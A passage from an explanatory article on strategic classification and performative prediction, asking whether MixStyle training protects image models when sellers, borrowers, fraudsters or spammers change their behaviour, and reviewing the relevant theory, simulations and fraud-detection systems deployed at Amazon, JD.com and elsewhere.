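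Strategic responses can also change how a feature relates to the label. MixStyle changes an image's style but keeps its label, which reasonably imitates sellers who restyle photos of unchanged products. This is the best reason to expect some benefit, but it applies only to the statistics that MixStyle mixes. If sellers start adding boxes, the link between boxes and good products weakens in the same way as the link between books and good students, and nothing in the training prepares the network for this.

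Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, derive a bound on how much worse a model can do once people respond:

error after the response ≤ error on the source data + lowest combined error of any single model on both datasets + half the distance between the datasets

The bound has the same form as a classic result for ordinary domain shift, but the second dataset is now D(θ), which doesn't exist until the model is in use. A developer therefore can't measure the distance in advance by comparing the available domains. Chen and colleagues suggest domain-generalisation techniques might help find models that work both before and after people respond, but they leave this to future work.

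Institutions usually deal with such shifts by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would return the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if

θ* minimises, over θ, the average of L(θ, z) over examples z drawn from D(θ*)

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the weights. If β measures the smoothness, γ the curvature of the bowl and ε the strength of the reaction, the condition is ε < γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The losses of deep networks are not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover the networks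 that use MixStyle.

Retraining can also cycle without settling. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Something similar could happen in the marketplace. Sellers restyle their photos, so the retrained model drops style and relies on the box. Sellers then buy boxes and stop restyling, which makes style informative again, and the next model returns to it. Mixing could break this cycle by keeping the weight on style low in every round, but sellers could still game the model by buying boxes.

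Even where a stable model exists, it may not be the most accurate, because it is only the best model for the data it produces. Another model might produce data that are easier to predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence the data, there may be no single stable model, or finding one may be computationally intractable. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule for every strategic-classification problem, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is wrong.

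### Gaming and real improvement

A response to a model can also be exactly what the institution hoped for. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what happens to the true outcome. They define the improvement that a classifier encourages as

average true outcome after people respond − average true outcome before

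If this is positive, the classifier encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same historical correlation. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

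A decision rule can sometimes improve an outcome even if it rewards features that don't cause it. A score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but applicants will study if that is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a rule that uses only a symptom of quality still raises quality, because changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone.

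Some responses are hard to classify. Chen and colleagues describe a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings, whose score penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings. The applicant uses all the savings to pay down debt, which raises the score but leaves their net debt at $20,000. They might be a better risk because they pay less interest, or a worse one because they have no savings left for an emergency.

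MixStyle does not distinguish gaming from improvement. A sharper, better-lit photo may increase sales, so if the marketplace wants to predict which products will sell, a seller who takes one may have improved the outcome. A model trained to ignore sharpness and lighting would give sellers less reason to take such photos and would miss some of their effect on sales. If the marketplace wants to judge the product itself, the same photo is closer to gaming, even though the network, images and mixing are identical.

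Using only causal features offers stronger protection, at least in theory. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give the example of a bank that knows applicants' income, which affects whether they can repay, and their education, which predicts repayment only because both depend on social background. They multiply the benefit of acceptance by a prize δ, so the best response becomes

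Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises δ × h(x′) − c(x, x′)

where h is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An applicant will now spend up to δ.

In simulations, they designed classifiers for one value of δ and tested them with others. When applicants were willing to spend more than expected, a classifier restricted to the causal feature stayed optimal, while one that also used the other feature made more errors. The causal classifier sets a threshold high enough that applicants whose ability to repay is in doubt can pass only by improving that ability, so accepting those who pass is correct.

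This result requires that everyone in the doubtful range can improve enough to remove the doubt. When luck also affects the outcome, Góis and colleagues prove the weaker result that the best causal classifier's loss stays below a fixed limit however much people adapt, while the loss of a classifier that uses the other features has no such limit. However, the causal classifier doesn't use any predictive information those other features contain. Nearly all the experiments used synthetic data, with some real feature values in one set.

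MixStyle divides an image differently, into feature statistics and spatial patterns. A luxury box is a spatial pattern, so mixing preserves it even though it has no effect on the product. Lighting is mostly captured by feature statistics, so mixing alters it, though it may well affect sales. To use the result by Góis and colleagues, a developer would need to know which visual features cause the outcome, and good accuracy on new artistic styles doesn't show that.

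### Experiments with simulated and real responses

Literature searches found no experiment in which real or simulated people respond strategically to a network trained with MixStyle or another form of feature-statistic mixing, although such an experiment may exist. The closest studies test other training methods.

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) is the closest work on images. Its opponents alter CIFAR-10 images within a pixel limit, as in an ordinary pixel attack, but benefit only from certain mistakes. For example, someone who tampers with road signs might gain more from making a model read "stop" as "yield" than from making it confuse one turning restriction with another. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained 18-layer network against opponents with different aims.

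| Mistakes that benefit the opponent | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 45.5 |
| Three wrong classes for each true class | 58.5 on average |
| One wrong class for each true class | 69.9 on average |
| None (unaltered images) | 79.8 |

A network with plain training scored 93.1% on unaltered images, about 13 points higher than the network trained against every possible mistake. Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained networks only on the attacks that a self-interested opponent would choose. These networks did much better than adversarially trained ones against such opponents, and generally kept more of their accuracy on unaltered images. A wrong guess about the opponent's aims reduced the benefit, though often by a manageable amount.

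Knowing what people want can therefore reduce the downsides of a defence, but Ehrenberg and colleagues still searched for harmful changes during training. MixStyle uses neither a search nor any information about incentives. The opponents in their study had a fixed pixel limit instead of a cost for each change, so the study leaves out the comparison of costs that decides the marketplace example.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, do include costs, but use tabular data instead of images. They simulated how people would respond to each classifier, using real data on card fraud and the Apontador spam data. They set the costs so that about half the people changed their features in the first round. Methods that learn over time could retrain for ten rounds. The table gives percent accuracy after people respond.

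| Training | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| Repeated retraining | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Anticipates changes in features | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Anticipates changes in features and outcomes | 86.6 | 92.4 |

Retraining helped on the fraud data. On the spam data, its 1.8-point advantage was smaller than the standard error of 2.4 points, and its accuracy fell over successive rounds. Anticipating the response worked better than retraining on both datasets and didn't require waiting for anyone to respond. The method in the last row also allowed for changes in the true outcome and learned from the responses it observed, which together added about eight more points on each dataset.

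Part of that last advantage comes from the design of the simulation. Horowitz and Rosenfeld used a fitted model to determine how changing a causal feature affected the true label, and they built in regions where such changes helped or did harm. In real card fraud, a criminal who adjusts an order is still a criminal, so the comparison between plain training, retraining and anticipating changed features is more relevant.

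There is much less evidence from real people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders already use mobile-phone records to score applicants for digital credit. People faced different decision rules and could change their behaviour in response. Rules that accounted for the cost of manipulation classified people more accurately than standard machine learning did. This supports the central idea of strategic classification outside a simulation, but the rules required estimates of what each kind of manipulation costs, which MixStyle does not use.

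### Fraud and spam systems in use

Companies that fight fraud see this behaviour regularly. *FraudFox*, a paper from Amazon, describes fraudsters who "poke" around a system looking for holes, and whose orders then gather just below the threshold for sending them to an investigator.

The cutoff for passing an order depends on its price. FraudFox passes an order when the expected profit from passing it is higher than from investigating it. Suppose the profit margin is 10%, an investigation costs $10, and delaying an honest customer costs $20 in lost goodwill. The formula in *FraudFox* passes a $500 order if the estimated probability of fraud is below about 15%, and a $50 order if it is below 50%. A fraudster whose orders have an estimated fraud probability of 30% can therefore get through by buying cheaper things, without doing anything to look more honest.

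FraudFox responds by learning more from orders near the line. When investigators establish whether an order was fraudulent, the system gives it the weight

β × e^(−αD)

where D is the order's distance from the line, and α and β are adjustable settings. With α = 1, an order right on the line counts about 2.7 times as much as one at distance 1. The system also gradually forgets old patterns. Amazon reports lower losses after introducing it, but shows the reduction only in a graph without figures.

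*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the online retailer JD.com in which a language model investigates suspicious cases and human experts accept or correct its analyses. In online tests, experts accepted 82% of the analyses. During a further 90-day evaluation, the system's performance declined twice because fraud tactics changed. It recovered both times, and model updates raised its maximum acceptance rate by around 3.5%.

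Staff could also add new tactics to the system's knowledge base immediately, so retraining was only part of the response. The acceptance rate measures how often experts agreed with the system, not how much fraud it stopped. Still, the case suggests that tactics can change enough within three months to matter, and that an organisation with experts constantly labelling new cases can catch up.

*MANTIS* (2025) trained a detector of malicious web domains on one week of data and left it unchanged. Precision, the share of flagged domains that really were malicious, stayed within 3% on average for three weeks, but the decline became noticeable after 14 days. The researchers retrain the deployed system daily because they have the resources to, and they advise others to retrain at least every two weeks. These measurements do not separate attackers' reactions to MANTIS from other changes on the internet.

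Retraining is not always enough to maintain performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows fraud detectors over four successive periods, though the study did not involve a deployed system. F1, which penalises both missed fraud and false alarms, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained models kept an advantage of 6.4% to 9.5% over an unchanged one, but they also declined. The model trained on the third period had the highest F1 in both the first and last periods, so the benefit of retraining may have come from more representative data rather than from keeping up with new tactics. Fraud also fell from 3.49% of cases to 3.13% between the second and third periods, which can lower F1 even if fraudsters do not change their tactics.

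Spam filters show a similar decline. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) tests filters on emails sent later than those in their training data, and finds that performance tends to fall as spammers change their approach. Filters trained against a model of the spammer did better than a standard filter on many of the test sets. The emails are real, but their senders were reacting to the filters in use at the time, not the ones in the experiment.

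A developer could combine MixStyle with regular retraining. Each round would mix in the styles people had adopted since the previous one, which the original source domains could not include. The training data would still lack people's reactions to the newest model, and investigators would have to provide the labels, as they do at Amazon and JD.com.
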